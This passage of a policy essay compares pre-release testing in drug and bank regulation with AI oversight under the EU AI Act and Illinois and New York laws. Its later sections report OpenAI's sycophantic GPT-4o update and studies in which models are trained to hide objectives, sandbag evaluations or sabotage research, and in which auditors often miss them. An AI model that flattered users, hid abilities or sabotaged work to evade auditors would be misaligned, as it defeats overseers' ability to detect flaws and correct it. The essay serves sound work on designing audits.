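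This arrangement saves work, but several people can end up relying on the same unchecked test. The examiner trusts the auditor, who trusts the validator, who may have trusted the developer's data. In late 2025 the Federal Reserve told examiners to rely more on internal audit, where it is satisfactory, to confirm that a bank has fixed a problem. That makes sense when the auditors test the fix themselves, but the evidence is much weaker if they only confirm that a manager approved it.

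The new limits on "matters requiring attention" restrict what examiners can formally criticize but don't reduce their access. For serious failures, supervisors can issue binding orders and impose fines, but a large bank can still take years to fix a problem they have found. In 2020 the Federal Reserve and the OCC ordered Citigroup to fix weaknesses in its risk management and data, and the OCC fined it $400 million. In July 2024 they fined it another $136 million because it had made too little progress.

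Bank examination reports are confidential, partly because news of a weakness could make depositors withdraw their money, so outsiders learn even less about most bank examinations than about FDA inspections. In the EU's simulated attacks, the authority also receives the testers' report before it decides whether to issue an attestation, but customers do not see the report.

### Requests for documents from AI developers

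The AI Office would usually begin by requesting documents. Article 91 of the AI Act lets the European Commission demand the records a developer must keep, including those of its adversarial tests. The Commission can also ask for anything else it needs to judge compliance, which could include full transcripts of attacks that a model report only summarizes. Lawyers may answer for a developer, but the developer remains responsible and can be fined if the answer is wrong, incomplete or misleading.

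The Commission made its first requests in August 2026, asking leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Several of the developers had disclosed security incidents a few weeks earlier. By late November, the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

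A request for documents works best if the office knows what is missing. A developer might hand over everything about its official red-team exercise without mentioning an informal one that went badly. An inspector on site might hear about the informal exercise from staff or find it on a shared drive. Articles 91 to 93 do not provide for such visits, although the Commission can inspect the premises of very large online platforms under the Digital Services Act. For AI developers, the threat of a fine and the confidential channel for employees must partly compensate for the lack of inspections.

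### When officials test the model themselves

The AI Office can also evaluate a model under *Article 92* of the EU AI Act, after consulting the AI Board, which represents EU governments. It can do this only if the documents were not enough to judge compliance or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists.

Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), officials can demand access to a model's weights, its source code, and the computers that host it, and can demand the ability to inspect and change its internal state while it runs. They can ask for as much access as the developer's own employees have, and the developer may not add technical restrictions that seriously hamper the evaluation. The regulation entered into force on August 10, 2026, according to the Future of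 Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

The Commission can also require the developer to switch off any logging of the evaluators' activity, so that the test questions stay secret.

The AI Office could repeat many AI tests in days, while the FDA would need years and thousands of new patients to repeat a large drug trial. Suppose a developer reported no harmful answers to 520 unrelated prompts, and officials then found that the model gave harmful answers to 1% of similar prompts. At that rate, the chance of getting no harmful answers in the developer's test would be 0.99⁵²⁰, or about 0.5%, so officials would have good reason to ask for the original transcripts.

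A mismatch between the officials' results and the developer's would not prove fraud, because the officials might have used better attacks or a slightly different version of the model. To check the developer's results, they would need the version it tested, with the same safeguards and settings. If the developer did not keep that version, its results would be much harder to check.

The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the evaluation, choosing them through an open call, from a standing list or from the scientific panel. It has to consider whether they share owners, managers or staff with a developer, and whether they have had a contract with any developer in at least the previous 12 months. A recent contract does not automatically rule them out, which is useful because the people with the most experience of testing frontier models have often worked with the companies that make them.

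The developer can object to an expert, but the Commission chooses. This removes the main conflict of interest in the Code of Practice, though the public will usually be using the model already.

### From a bad finding to a recall

Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission can ask a developer to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation raises a serious and well-supported concern about it. The Commission can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that in September 2026, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman publicly raised the possibility of a recall "in extreme cases".

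One part of Article 93 lets the Commission request steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation and legal representatives, but does not mention Article 55, which contains the duty to test. The Commission could still fine a developer that skipped its adversarial tests, or act on a risk that the Commission found in its own evaluation. Its power to order the developer to run the missing tests is less clear.

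Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. It normally has five years to act. In urgent cases, the implementing regulation lets it order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before opening formal proceedings. This power is the closest EU equivalent to the FDA's clinical hold, but it is harder to use. The Commission needs initial evidence of a violation and a risk of serious damage, while the FDA can stop a trial because the sponsor has supplied too little information.

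### The Illinois audit

From January 2028, Illinois will require a yearly outside audit of developers' compliance with Section 10 of its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. That section requires developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report on each new model. The audit does not cover the duties to report safety incidents and protect whistleblowers, which are in other sections, although some law firms describe it as covering the whole Act.

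The auditor checks whether the promised tests took place but does not have to run new ones. If a developer's framework promises that biologists will try to get dangerous advice from the model, the auditor can look for the biologists' contracts, working hours and results. The developer could still pass the audit if the biologists did this work but missed an obvious way to get such advice.

The audit could still uncover false reporting about tests. Section 10 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they are reasonable and made in good faith. An auditor could therefore compare a developer's published test summary with the original transcripts, as an FDA inspector compares a sponsor's figures with patients' charts. The Act doesn't specify this step, so whether auditors take it will depend on how thorough they choose to be.

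Auditors must get all the material reasonably necessary for their work, including unredacted versions of what the developer published. The developer can make them read this material on its premises and forbid them to take notes or remove copies. These limits protect secrets such as instructions for making a weapon. But they could also leave an auditor unable to prove later what a document contained, which is why FDA inspectors keep copies.

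The auditor's report must include:

- whether the developer has substantially complied
- any material departures from the rules, the reasons for them and recommended improvements
- a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority
- who did the audit and any conflicts of interest they had
- the methods used and the kinds of information reviewed
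- the lead auditor's signature

DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out that the law does not define "internal controls". One auditor might examine how the company stops managers from changing test results, while another might only review an organization chart. The report's required description of methods should help readers tell which was done, unless it is redacted.

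Vague promises are another problem. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, cites a framework under which a developer "may also solicit external expert input". An auditor could never find a breach of that sentence. The center suggests that the state issue guidance on what counts as an adequate audit, and that other states set standards for the frameworks themselves. The second proposal would do more, because unless the law requires stronger promises, even an excellent auditor can only hold a company to weak ones.

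### What Illinois officials will see

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The developer may remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can.

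State officials can request the report, but the Act says they receive it "with redactions". DLA Piper notes that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted version, although the developer must keep one while the model is in use and for five years afterwards. But the Act exempts unredacted reports held by the state from public-records requests, so legislators seem to have expected officials to obtain some of them. The attorney general could probably get one during a lawsuit, but might need to read it before deciding whether to sue.

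The weakest part of the Illinois system is that the developer initially decides what to remove from a report about its own conduct, and the regulator sees only what is left. An FDA reviewer can read a trade secret and still withhold it from the public. Illinois could protect secrets the same way by giving the full report to a few officials, who already have to restrict access to reports about the developer's internal use of its models.

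There is a case for some confidentiality. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) warns that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits. A developer that fears this might share as little as possible with its auditor. The FDA's treatment of quality assurance reports addresses a similar worry, but FDA inspectors can examine the raw data themselves. Illinois officials have no comparable right of inspection under this Act, so the audit report may be their only detailed account.

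The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Violations include failing to get an audit, making banned misleading statements and not following the framework. The smallest companies the audit rule covers have annual revenue just above $500 million, so a $1 million penalty is about 0.2% of that. The maximum EU fine for them would be at least €15 million.

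### New York does not require an audit

Published accounts of New York's RAISE Act disagree because the law changed after the governor signed it. The version Governor Hochul signed in December 2025 required a yearly independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). That version also gave state officials access to unredacted safety protocols. Kilpatrick's *From Transparency to Oversight*, another law firm's summary, described the audit but warned that agreed amendments might remove it.

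The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* replaces the original article with one that contains no audit requirement. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that Governor Hochul signed the amendment on March 27, 2026. The replacement takes effect in January 2027, so the original audit duty will never apply to anyone.

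Some accounts still repeat parts of the old version of New York's law. A July 2026 Skadden memo correctly described the Illinois audit as unique, but it gave New York's original thresholds for cost and casualties, which the amendment had removed.

New York developers must still explain in their frameworks how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and they could be fined for breaking a promise to use them. The state's new AI office can also consider further reporting and publication requirements, and could perhaps use that power to ask for more detailed test results. But the power refers only to reporting and publication, so a rule forcing developers to hire auditors would be hard to justify, especially since legislators deleted the audit requirement from the law.

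## When the requirements were met and the flaw was missed

A complete and honest test report can still miss a serious flaw. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx after trials in more patients than international guidelines recommend, but it turned out to cause heart attacks. Two American mortgage companies reported passing a government stress test every quarter until shortly before they collapsed. Unlike the laboratories that invented data, these companies had largely done what their regulators asked.

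### Vioxx: a warning nobody had to follow up

Merck developed Vioxx (rofecoxib) for arthritis and other pain, hoping it would cause fewer stomach ulcers than older drugs such as naproxen. The FDA approved it in May 1999. By then about 5,000 patients had taken it without any sign of extra heart attacks or strokes, according to the FDA's *Vioxx (rofecoxib) Questions and Answers* (2004). That was more than three times the 1,500 patients recommended for testing a drug meant for long-term use. But *The sad story of Vioxx, and what we should learn from it* points out that the trials had lasted only three to six months and involved low-risk patients.

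Merck then ran a larger trial called VIGOR, in 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis. Half took Vioxx, at twice the highest dose recommended for long-term use, and half took naproxen. The trial was designed to compare how often the two drugs caused stomach problems, and Vioxx caused fewer. But over about nine months, 0.4% of the Vioxx patients had a heart attack, compared with 0.1% of the naproxen patients.

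Merck's researchers argued that naproxen had protected the heart, NEJM Journal Watch reports. VIGOR had no placebo group, so its results couldn't show which drug caused the difference. Vioxx might have quadrupled the risk, naproxen might have cut it by three-quarters, or both drugs might have had some effect. To explain the whole difference, naproxen would have had to protect the heart far better than aspirin, which doctors prescribe for that purpose and which prevents only about a quarter to a third of heart attacks. But VIGOR's patients had fewer than 25 heart attacks in total, so the true difference could have been well below fourfold.

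The FDA received the results in June 2000, discussed them with outside advisers in February 2001, and added them to Vioxx's label in April 2002, 22 months after receiving them. At the time, the agency had to negotiate label wording with the company and could not order a new safety trial of a drug already on sale. It could have started proceedings to withdraw Vioxx, but that was a drastic step to take on ambiguous evidence. In 2007, Congress gave the FDA the power to order label changes and safety trials.

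The cardiovascular risk showed up in a trial Merck was running to see whether Vioxx prevented colon polyps. The three-year trial, called APPROVe, compared the drug with a placebo in 2,586 patients. Patients on Vioxx had 1.50 heart attacks, strokes or similar events per 100 patient-years, against 0.78 on the placebo. That is about one extra event for every 140 people who take the drug for a year. CMAJ (2004) reported that the trial stopped two months early. Merck withdrew Vioxx worldwide on September 30, 2004.

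The FDA explained that the extra risk appeared only after 18 months of treatment, which would have been too late for the original trials to detect. But in 2006 the APPROVe researchers corrected an error in their statistical analysis, and the corrected result no longer clearly supported an 18-month delay.

More than 80 million patients had taken Vioxx by the time Merck withdrew it. In *Failing the Public Health* (2004), the cardiologist Eric Topol blamed both Merck and the FDA for ignoring warning signs. The more serious failure probably came in the four years after VIGOR, when the FDA had noticed a possible harm but had no power to make Merck run the placebo-controlled trial that would have resolved the question. APPROVe began enrolling patients in 2000, so another trial of the same size would not have been much faster, but one several times larger could have been.

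### JPMorgan: a lower number from a new model

In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. Traders in London held them for the Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare deposits. A US Senate subcommittee published its findings in March 2013 as *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades*.

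In January 2012 the office's value-at-risk, its estimate of how much it could lose in a day, rose above the bank's limit. The office could have reduced its positions. It was developing a new risk model, on the theory that the old one overstated the danger, and it pressed the bank's model reviewers to approve it quickly, which they did at the end of the month. For the same day in January, the old model put value-at-risk at $132 million and the new one put it at $66 million.

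A group separate from the developers had reviewed the model, which satisfied the basic requirement of SR 11-7, the guidance then in force. With the estimate back under the limit, the traders kept buying. The portfolio's face value grew from $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion by the end of March.

Investigators later found that the model ran on a series of spreadsheets and that staff had to copy figures between them by hand. To measure how much a rate had moved, the developer meant to divide the change by the average of the old and new rates, but one formula divided it by their sum, which is twice the average. This halved every measured movement and made the market look calmer than it was. The mistake was probably only part of the reason for the lower estimate, because the office had expected the new method to give lower figures even when it worked properly.

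The reviewers warned that the manual spreadsheet process was prone to error and asked the office to automate it. They approved the model before the office had done so, after only limited backtesting, and the office never finished the work. Their objection had no effect on the model's use, although under the 2011 guidance effective challenge requires influence as well as expertise.

Other people also had warnings. The office exceeded its risk limits more than 330 times between January and April 2012, and the bank had told the OCC that a new model would sharply reduce the office's value-at-risk. The subcommittee criticized the OCC for not looking into this. The bank scrapped the model in May and corrected the office's average value-at-risk for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million. The following year, the bank paid American and British regulators $920 million in penalties.

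A replacement model deserves more suspicion when a firm adopts it just as the old model's results indicate that the firm should stop. If JPMorgan had kept running both models for a few months, managers would have had to explain every day why one estimate was twice the other.

### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac: a test set in law

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy American home loans from banks or guarantee them. By mid-2008 they held or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of mortgages. A 1992 law created a regulator for the two companies, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), and required it to design a stress test. Each company had to hold enough capital to survive ten years of heavy mortgage losses and extreme interest rates, plus 30% for management and operational risks.

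OFHEO spent almost a decade on the test, which took effect in 2002. In a paper published by Fannie Mae, the economist Joseph Stiglitz and two colleagues concluded that a company meeting the standard had an "effectively zero" risk of insolvency. Both companies reported more capital than the test required in all 24 quarters it was in force, although Fannie Mae's corrected accounts later showed that it had barely met the requirement in 2003. In September 2008 the government deemed both companies insolvent and took control of them. They eventually received $187.5 billion from the Treasury.

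In *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, Frame, Gerardi and Willen rebuilt the part of the test that dealt with 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, about three-quarters of the companies' business. OFHEO had estimated its model using loans made between 1979 and 1997 and never updated the estimates. Borrowers' behaviour then changed. In data from before 2000, people who borrowed more than 90% of a home's value were about four times as likely to default as those who borrowed less than 60%. By the end of 2008, they were 16 times as likely. During the crisis, actual defaults were four to five times what OFHEO's model predicted.

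Frame, Gerardi and Willen then calculated the losses that a better-maintained model would have projected under OFHEO's own house-price scenario. The law required the companies to hold capital of at least 0.45% of the mortgages they guaranteed. The table shows when the projected losses would have exceeded that minimum.

| Model | Projected losses exceed 0.45% | Projected losses when the government took over |
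|---|---|---|
| OFHEO's original | Third quarter of 2008 | 0.51% |
| Same model, updated every quarter | Fourth quarter of 2007 | 1.70% |
| Updated, with more data on borrowers and local conditions | Near the end of 2007 | About 3.70% |

Routine updating would therefore have given OFHEO about nine months' more warning. The scenario was also too mild. It had house prices rising slightly for two and a half years and then falling 11% from their peak, but they actually fell almost 18%. Frame and colleagues calculate that, with the real path of prices and the best of the three models, projected losses would have exceeded the minimum in the third quarter of 2006, two years before the takeover.

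They do not blame OFHEO for failing to foresee the size of the crash, which surprised most people. A test scenario severe enough to ensure that neither company could ever fail might cost more than it was worth. They also point to a flaw that updating would not have fixed. The test covered only loans the companies already had, but more than half of the mortgages that defaulted in 2008 had been made in 2006 and 2007. Congress's auditors had advised against including future loans because any forecast of them would be speculative.

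OFHEO had reasons for not changing the model. The law required that anyone with the right data be able to run the test, so the agency published every equation. Its acting director told Congress in 1999 that the model "can't be a black box", because the companies needed to predict their capital requirements and investors needed to check them. But any significant change then had to go through a long public process. Frame and colleagues argue that this turned the test into a "compliance exercise" and would have allowed the companies to take risks that the model measured badly, but they don't show that the companies did so deliberately.

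Politics made change even harder. The two companies spent $172.4 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2007, and OFHEO depended on Congress for its budget every year. After the agency investigated Fannie Mae's accounts, its initial budget for 2005 required that its director be replaced before it could spend the money.

The Federal Reserve now risks a milder version of this problem because it has agreed to seek public comment on material changes to its stress-test models. It is in a stronger position than OFHEO was because it doesn't rely on Congress for its budget and plans to consult on new scenarios every year. But OFHEO's experience supports Michael Barr's warning that a published test can become rigid.

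### German banks: the same borrower, a lower risk

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) provides broader evidence than these cases, which could be unlucky exceptions. It covers 1,603 banks in Germany, 45 of which had chosen to use their own models to calculate how much capital they needed. These 45 were large banks and accounted for about half of the loans in the data. They estimated each corporate borrower's probability of default within a year, and a lower estimate reduced the capital the bank needed.

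Supervisors had to approve each model, and the bank then had to check it every year. The supervisors could not examine every model at once, so banks moved their loans to the new system in stages from 2007. For several years, a bank's estimates determined how much capital it had to hold for some loans but not for others, though it had to report the estimates for both.

This let Behn and colleagues compare two banks' estimates of the chance that the same company would default, made in the same year, when the estimate affected capital requirements at one bank but not yet at the other. They found that estimates were 22% to 29% lower where they affected capital. For a typical borrower, that cut the capital required for the loan by about 12.5% to 17.5%.

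The averages for 2008 to 2012 point the same way.

| | Estimate affected capital | Estimate did not affect capital |
|---|---|---|
| Average predicted default rate | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate, depending on the year | 2.1% to 3.0% | 1.9% to 2.6% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

The loans that looked safer on paper defaulted more often. Banks also charged more for them, which suggests they knew these loans were risky. If capital requirements had reflected actual default rates, the banks would have needed another €34.7 billion for these loans, an increase of 76%.

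The two groups of loans might have differed in other ways because supervisors approved the models in a particular order, but comparing the same borrower in the same year deals with much of this. Banks were also expected to start with their best models, which should have made the estimates that affected capital more accurate. Those models were better at ranking borrowers from safest to riskiest, but they underestimated the overall level of risk. A validator who checked only the ranking would have passed them.

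The underestimates were also largest where banks had most to gain, such as when they had little spare capital. Behn and colleagues do not accuse anyone of fraud. They found no sign that banks lowered a borrower's estimate when a loan moved to the new system, but the problem was worse in loans made after the reform than in those made just before it. They compare this to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes less reliable once people are rewarded for meeting it. Bankers may have chosen whichever of two reasonable assumptions gave the lower estimate, or lent more to companies whose weaknesses the model didn't capture, and neither would look like misconduct to an examiner reviewing the file.

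The study covers larger corporate loans in one country during and after a financial crisis, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere. Regulators have since limited some of the choices banks can make in their models.

### GPT-4o: the testers who thought something was off

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The updated model flattered users, agreed with their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it on April 28. The company worried about its effects on users' mental health and on people who relied on ChatGPT emotionally.

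No law required any particular test, because the EU's duty to test did not begin until that August. OpenAI followed its own process, described in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Staff ran automated tests of the model's abilities, behaviour and safety. Experts also talked to the model in what the company informally called "vibe checks". Finally, a small group of users tried the update in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions of a product.

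The automated tests generally looked good, and users seemed to like the new version. Some experts thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they did not specifically identify flattery, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI had no test for flattery in its release process, even though it had discussed the risk for some time and its own published rules for the model discouraged flattery. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mainly with people trying to misuse the model.

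Managers had to decide whether to hold back an update that had scored well but made some experts uneasy. They released it, which the company later called "the wrong call". The programmer Simon Willison thought the biggest mistake was letting the results of the automated tests and the A/B test override the experts' concerns (Willison, 2025).

The A/B test was also poorly suited to finding this flaw. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it believes pushed the model towards telling people what they wanted to hear. It then judged the update partly by the same kind of ratings. A model that had learned to flatter people would do well on them, so the good result was weak evidence that the model was behaving properly.

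Each of the changes in the update had looked beneficial when tested separately, and OpenAI thinks that the combination caused the problem.

OpenAI promised several changes:

- It would treat problems with a model's behaviour, including deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a release, even without a precise measurement and even if A/B tests looked good.
- It would add tests for flattery and give more weight to experts' hands-on testing.
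- It would sometimes let volunteers try an update before the general release.
- It would announce even small updates and explain their known limitations.

The first of these matters most because it allows an expert's unease to stop a launch. But OpenAI's managers still decide when unease is serious enough, and they will face the same commercial pressure to release. A stronger version would require them to answer each objection in writing before the launch, so that a regulator could inspect the answers afterwards.

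OpenAI noticed the problem and reversed the update within days, while Vioxx stayed on sale for more than four years after VIGOR. A company can switch back to an older model much faster than it can repeat a drug trial. But someone has to notice the flaw first, and flattery was unusually easy to see because it appeared in ordinary conversations. Users would be much less likely to report occasional dangerous advice that they didn't recognize as dangerous.

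### Why the same kinds of failure recur

**The test stayed the same while the product or the world changed.** This was OFHEO's main mistake, and it is tempting because a stable test is fair and predictable. Updating helps only if someone is required to do it. A regulator could put an expiry date on a test's assumptions, so that they would lapse unless someone decided to renew them.

**The testers depended on the firm.** JPMorgan employed the people who reviewed its model, and OpenAI employed the experts who doubted the update. Merck had an obvious interest in how people interpreted VIGOR. But outside testers are not enough on their own. OFHEO was a government agency, and it still had to worry about Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac's allies in Congress.

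**In three of the cases, someone saw a warning but could not act on it.** Fixing that problem is at least as important as finding more flaws. In the APPROVe trial, by contrast, an independent safety board monitored the results with a clear duty to watch for harm to the patients, and the trial stopped early once the danger became apparent. Nobody had a comparable role for the millions of people taking Vioxx outside the trial.

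**The firm could influence the measure.** German banks' models produced lower risk estimates where those estimates saved the banks capital, and OpenAI trained its model on a signal similar to the one it used in testing. Neither required anyone to cheat. One protection is to compare the measure with something the firm has less reason to distort, as Behn, Haselmann and Vig did when they checked the banks' estimates against interest rates and actual defaults.

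### The case for checklists

Fixed lists of tests can do harm, though not necessarily more harm than good. A firm can end up running only the listed tests, even though regulators meant the list as a minimum. Passing can create false confidence, as it did with Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Staff who have to complete 50 required tests may also have no time to investigate a strange result that doesn't fit any of them.

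But one important advantage of lists is that they set a minimum. A careless drug company still has to test for genetic damage and birth defects, even if its scientists wouldn't think to. Expert judgement might work better at a firm with excellent staff and honest managers, but regulators also have to deal with firms that lack them.

A list of required tests also makes it easier to see what is missing. Before April 2025, OpenAI could release a model without testing it for flattery, and nobody had to explain why. If that test had been on the list, someone would have had to take responsibility for skipping it.

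Standard tests also let outsiders compare firms. Behn, Haselmann and Vig could detect the problem in Germany only because every bank had to estimate the same thing, the chance of default within a year, and report it to the central bank. If each bank had chosen its own definition of risk, the lower estimates might have looked like a difference in method. Researchers could also rebuild OFHEO's test and find its faults because the agency had published every equation.

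Behn and colleagues suggest that simple rules may work better than sophisticated ones because they give firms fewer choices to exploit. The older German rules generally applied the same capital charge to every corporate loan without an outside credit rating, so a bank had no reason to underestimate a borrower's risk. But because the rules didn't distinguish risky borrowers from safe ones, a bank could earn more interest by lending to a risky company without needing more capital.

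The strongest case is for a list of required tests that firms can't treat as complete. Drug law comes close, because the FDA can demand any "reasonably applicable" test beyond the standard studies. OFHEO had little freedom to go beyond its detailed list. OpenAI's experts were free to look for anything, but they could not stop the release.

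## Test designs that show whether testers can find flaws

A clean test report can mean the product is safe or the testers could not find its flaws. Suppose half of the models a team tests have a serious flaw, and the team never raises a false alarm. If the team finds 90% of flaws, a model it passes has a 9% chance of being flawed. If it finds only 20%, the chance is 44%, barely lower than the 50% chance before the test.

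To tell the two teams apart, a regulator needs to know how often each finds a real flaw. It can learn this by checking whether testers find flaws that someone else already knows about, as drug researchers have done for two decades.

### A drug that ought to fail

Some drugs lengthen the QT interval, the time the heart's main chambers take to fire and recover electrically on each beat. A longer interval can set off a fatal heart rhythm disturbance. The interval normally lasts around 400 milliseconds, and regulators worry about an average increase of only about 5, which a careless study could easily miss.

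ICH guideline E14, from 2005, therefore introduced the "thorough QT study". Volunteers, usually healthy, receive the new drug, a placebo and a positive control, which is a drug known to lengthen the interval slightly. The control is usually the antibiotic moxifloxacin, which adds roughly 10 to 14 milliseconds at its peak. The people who read the heart traces don't know who took what.

The researchers find the time after dosing when the new drug differs most from the placebo, and calculate a 90% confidence interval for the average difference at that time. If the upper end is below 10 milliseconds, the result is negative, meaning that the drug probably doesn't lengthen the QT interval by more than about 5 milliseconds.

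The control, by contrast, has to show an effect. According to the FDA's *E14 and S7B Clinical and Nonclinical Evaluation of QT/QTc Interval Prolongation* (2026), the lower end of the control's confidence interval must be above zero, and the study must be able to detect an effect of about 5 milliseconds. A lower end above 5 is one way to show that it can. Here are three invented results, in milliseconds, with confidence intervals in brackets.

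| Moxifloxacin | New drug | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| 12 (9 to 15) | 3 (0 to 6) | Negative, and the result counts |
| 4 (−1 to 9) | 3 (0 to 6) | The result does not count |
| 12 (9 to 15) | 8 (5 to 11) | Positive, so later trials need closer heart monitoring |

The new drug has the same figures in the first two rows. But in the second study, moxifloxacin would also have passed the 10-millisecond rule. Perhaps some volunteers didn't swallow their tablets, or the staff measured the traces badly. Whatever the reason, the study missed moxifloxacin's known effect, so it is poor evidence that the new drug has no such effect.

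The control's effect should also be about its usual size. If it is much smaller, the study may be underestimating every drug's effect. A control with a very large effect is also a problem, because a study that can detect an effect of 50 milliseconds might still miss one of 5 milliseconds.

Continuous heart recorders largely replaced the older machines in these studies without a formal approval process, because they performed well in those with a positive control. A regulator could judge new ways of testing AI by the same standard.

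The FDA lets a sponsor omit the separate control in some cases. The simplest is when volunteers have safely reached about twice the highest blood level expected in patients. If the drug has no visible effect at that level, a small measurement error matters less. But a successful control is evidence only about the effect it tests, so a study that detects moxifloxacin's effect on the heart could still miss liver damage.

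### Flaws planted in AI models

AI researchers can do something similar by training a model to have a particular flaw and asking auditors to find it. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) describes an experiment in which Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and gave it to four teams who did not know what the objective was. Three teams found it. Those three could study the model's internal workings and training data, while the fourth could only question the model.

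That result supports giving testers more access, but four teams are too few to measure a success rate, because three successes out of four are compatible with a true rate from about 19% to 99%. Anthropic could not simply repeat the game, because the players now knew the answer and there were few other experts to recruit.

Anthropic built AI auditors instead because it can restart them as often as it likes. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an AI auditor found the same hidden objective in 13% of attempts. Running many auditors in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%, partly because a single auditor tended to fixate on its first idea. Anthropic had used the same game to develop the auditor, so the auditor may succeed less often on unfamiliar models.

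For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 models, each with one of 14 kinds of hidden behaviour. They ran an AI auditor on each model 16 times with each set of tools, for 896 audits per set. The auditor identified the hidden behaviour in about 37% of audits when limited to ordinary conversation, and in more than half with the best tools. The scoring was lenient, because the auditor could submit up to ten guesses and needed only one to be right.

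The averages hide large differences between types of flaw. The auditor easily found flattery, which appeared in almost every answer. But in one group of models with a subtle bias against AI regulation, it never found the bias through ordinary conversation. A tester could therefore have a respectable overall detection rate while always missing one type of flaw.

All 56 models had a hidden behaviour, so the experiment could not measure how often the auditor would wrongly flag a harmless model as dangerous. A regulator would have no use for a tester who never missed a flaw only because they called every model dangerous.

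### Harmless models in the mix

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) included harmless models for this reason in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test, which could make a dangerous model look safe. One group of researchers prepared five models, two of which did worse on certain tests than they could have. They gave harmless models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the auditors.

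A team of three or four auditors had 160 person-hours to identify which of five models were sandbagging. They classified only one model correctly, missing one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly flagging all three harmless ones. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, they classified two correctly. Random guessing would get 2.5 right on average.

The extra training was more useful than that score suggests. Training on a single correct example brought out the full abilities of both sandbagging models. It also improved some harmless models, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. But a developer following the Code of Practice's rules on elicitation mainly needs to know what its model can do, and can learn that without knowing whether the model was sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues caution that models that sandbag for reasons of their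 own might resist this method better than models trained to underperform.

Anthropic's auditors did much better at an easier task. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's work, without training them to hide it, and mixed them with two harmless ones. A researcher using an AI auditing tool classified all five correctly within two hours.

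The tool's own report and average scores exposed only one saboteur. The tool usually flagged the incriminating transcripts among the roughly 2,100 it produced for the exercise, but averaging the scores and summarizing the results hid that evidence. The researcher caught the other two saboteurs by reading the transcripts with the worst scores. A regulator that saw only the summary would probably have missed them, so regulators have good reason to ask for the transcripts as well.

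A competent audit should catch these saboteurs, so they resemble a control drug with a very large effect. There are also only three of them. By the calculation behind the rule of three, an auditor who catches all three could still be missing up to 63% of similar saboteurs.

### Auditors who read the records

A compliance auditor may have to judge whether someone else's tests support the reported conclusion, without testing the model directly. Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, measured how well people do this. An expert carried out ten AI safety experiments honestly, then planted 33 flaws across 12 sabotaged versions designed to reach the wrong conclusion.

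Twenty-five auditors completed 104 audits, with up to 90 minutes of active work on each. They had the full research record and help from AI, and could run experiments. When auditors examined a record with a planted flaw, they fully identified the flaw in 17% of cases and partly identified it in another 9%. Sixteen of the 33 flaws were not even partly identified by anyone.

Auditors could find one major flaw and still miss others. In one record, four of five auditors fully identified a major flaw and the fifth partly identified it, but all five missed two other major flaws. A developer that fixed only the flaw they found could still publish a false conclusion.

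The auditors also estimated how likely each record was to be sabotaged. A regulator that flagged every record rated at least 54% likely would have caught 51% of the sabotaged records and wrongly flagged 31% of the honest ones. If half of all records were sabotaged, a record that wasn't flagged would still have about a 42% chance of being sabotaged. If 1% were sabotaged, about 98 of every 100 flagged records would be honest.

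A single auditor scored 22% on average, counting a partial identification as half. Combining the findings of all three to six auditors who had examined a record raised the score to 47%, assuming someone could tell the correct findings from the wrong ones. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 fully identified 32% of the flaws on average, even though it could not run experiments. The sample was small, so its advantage over people might be due to chance.

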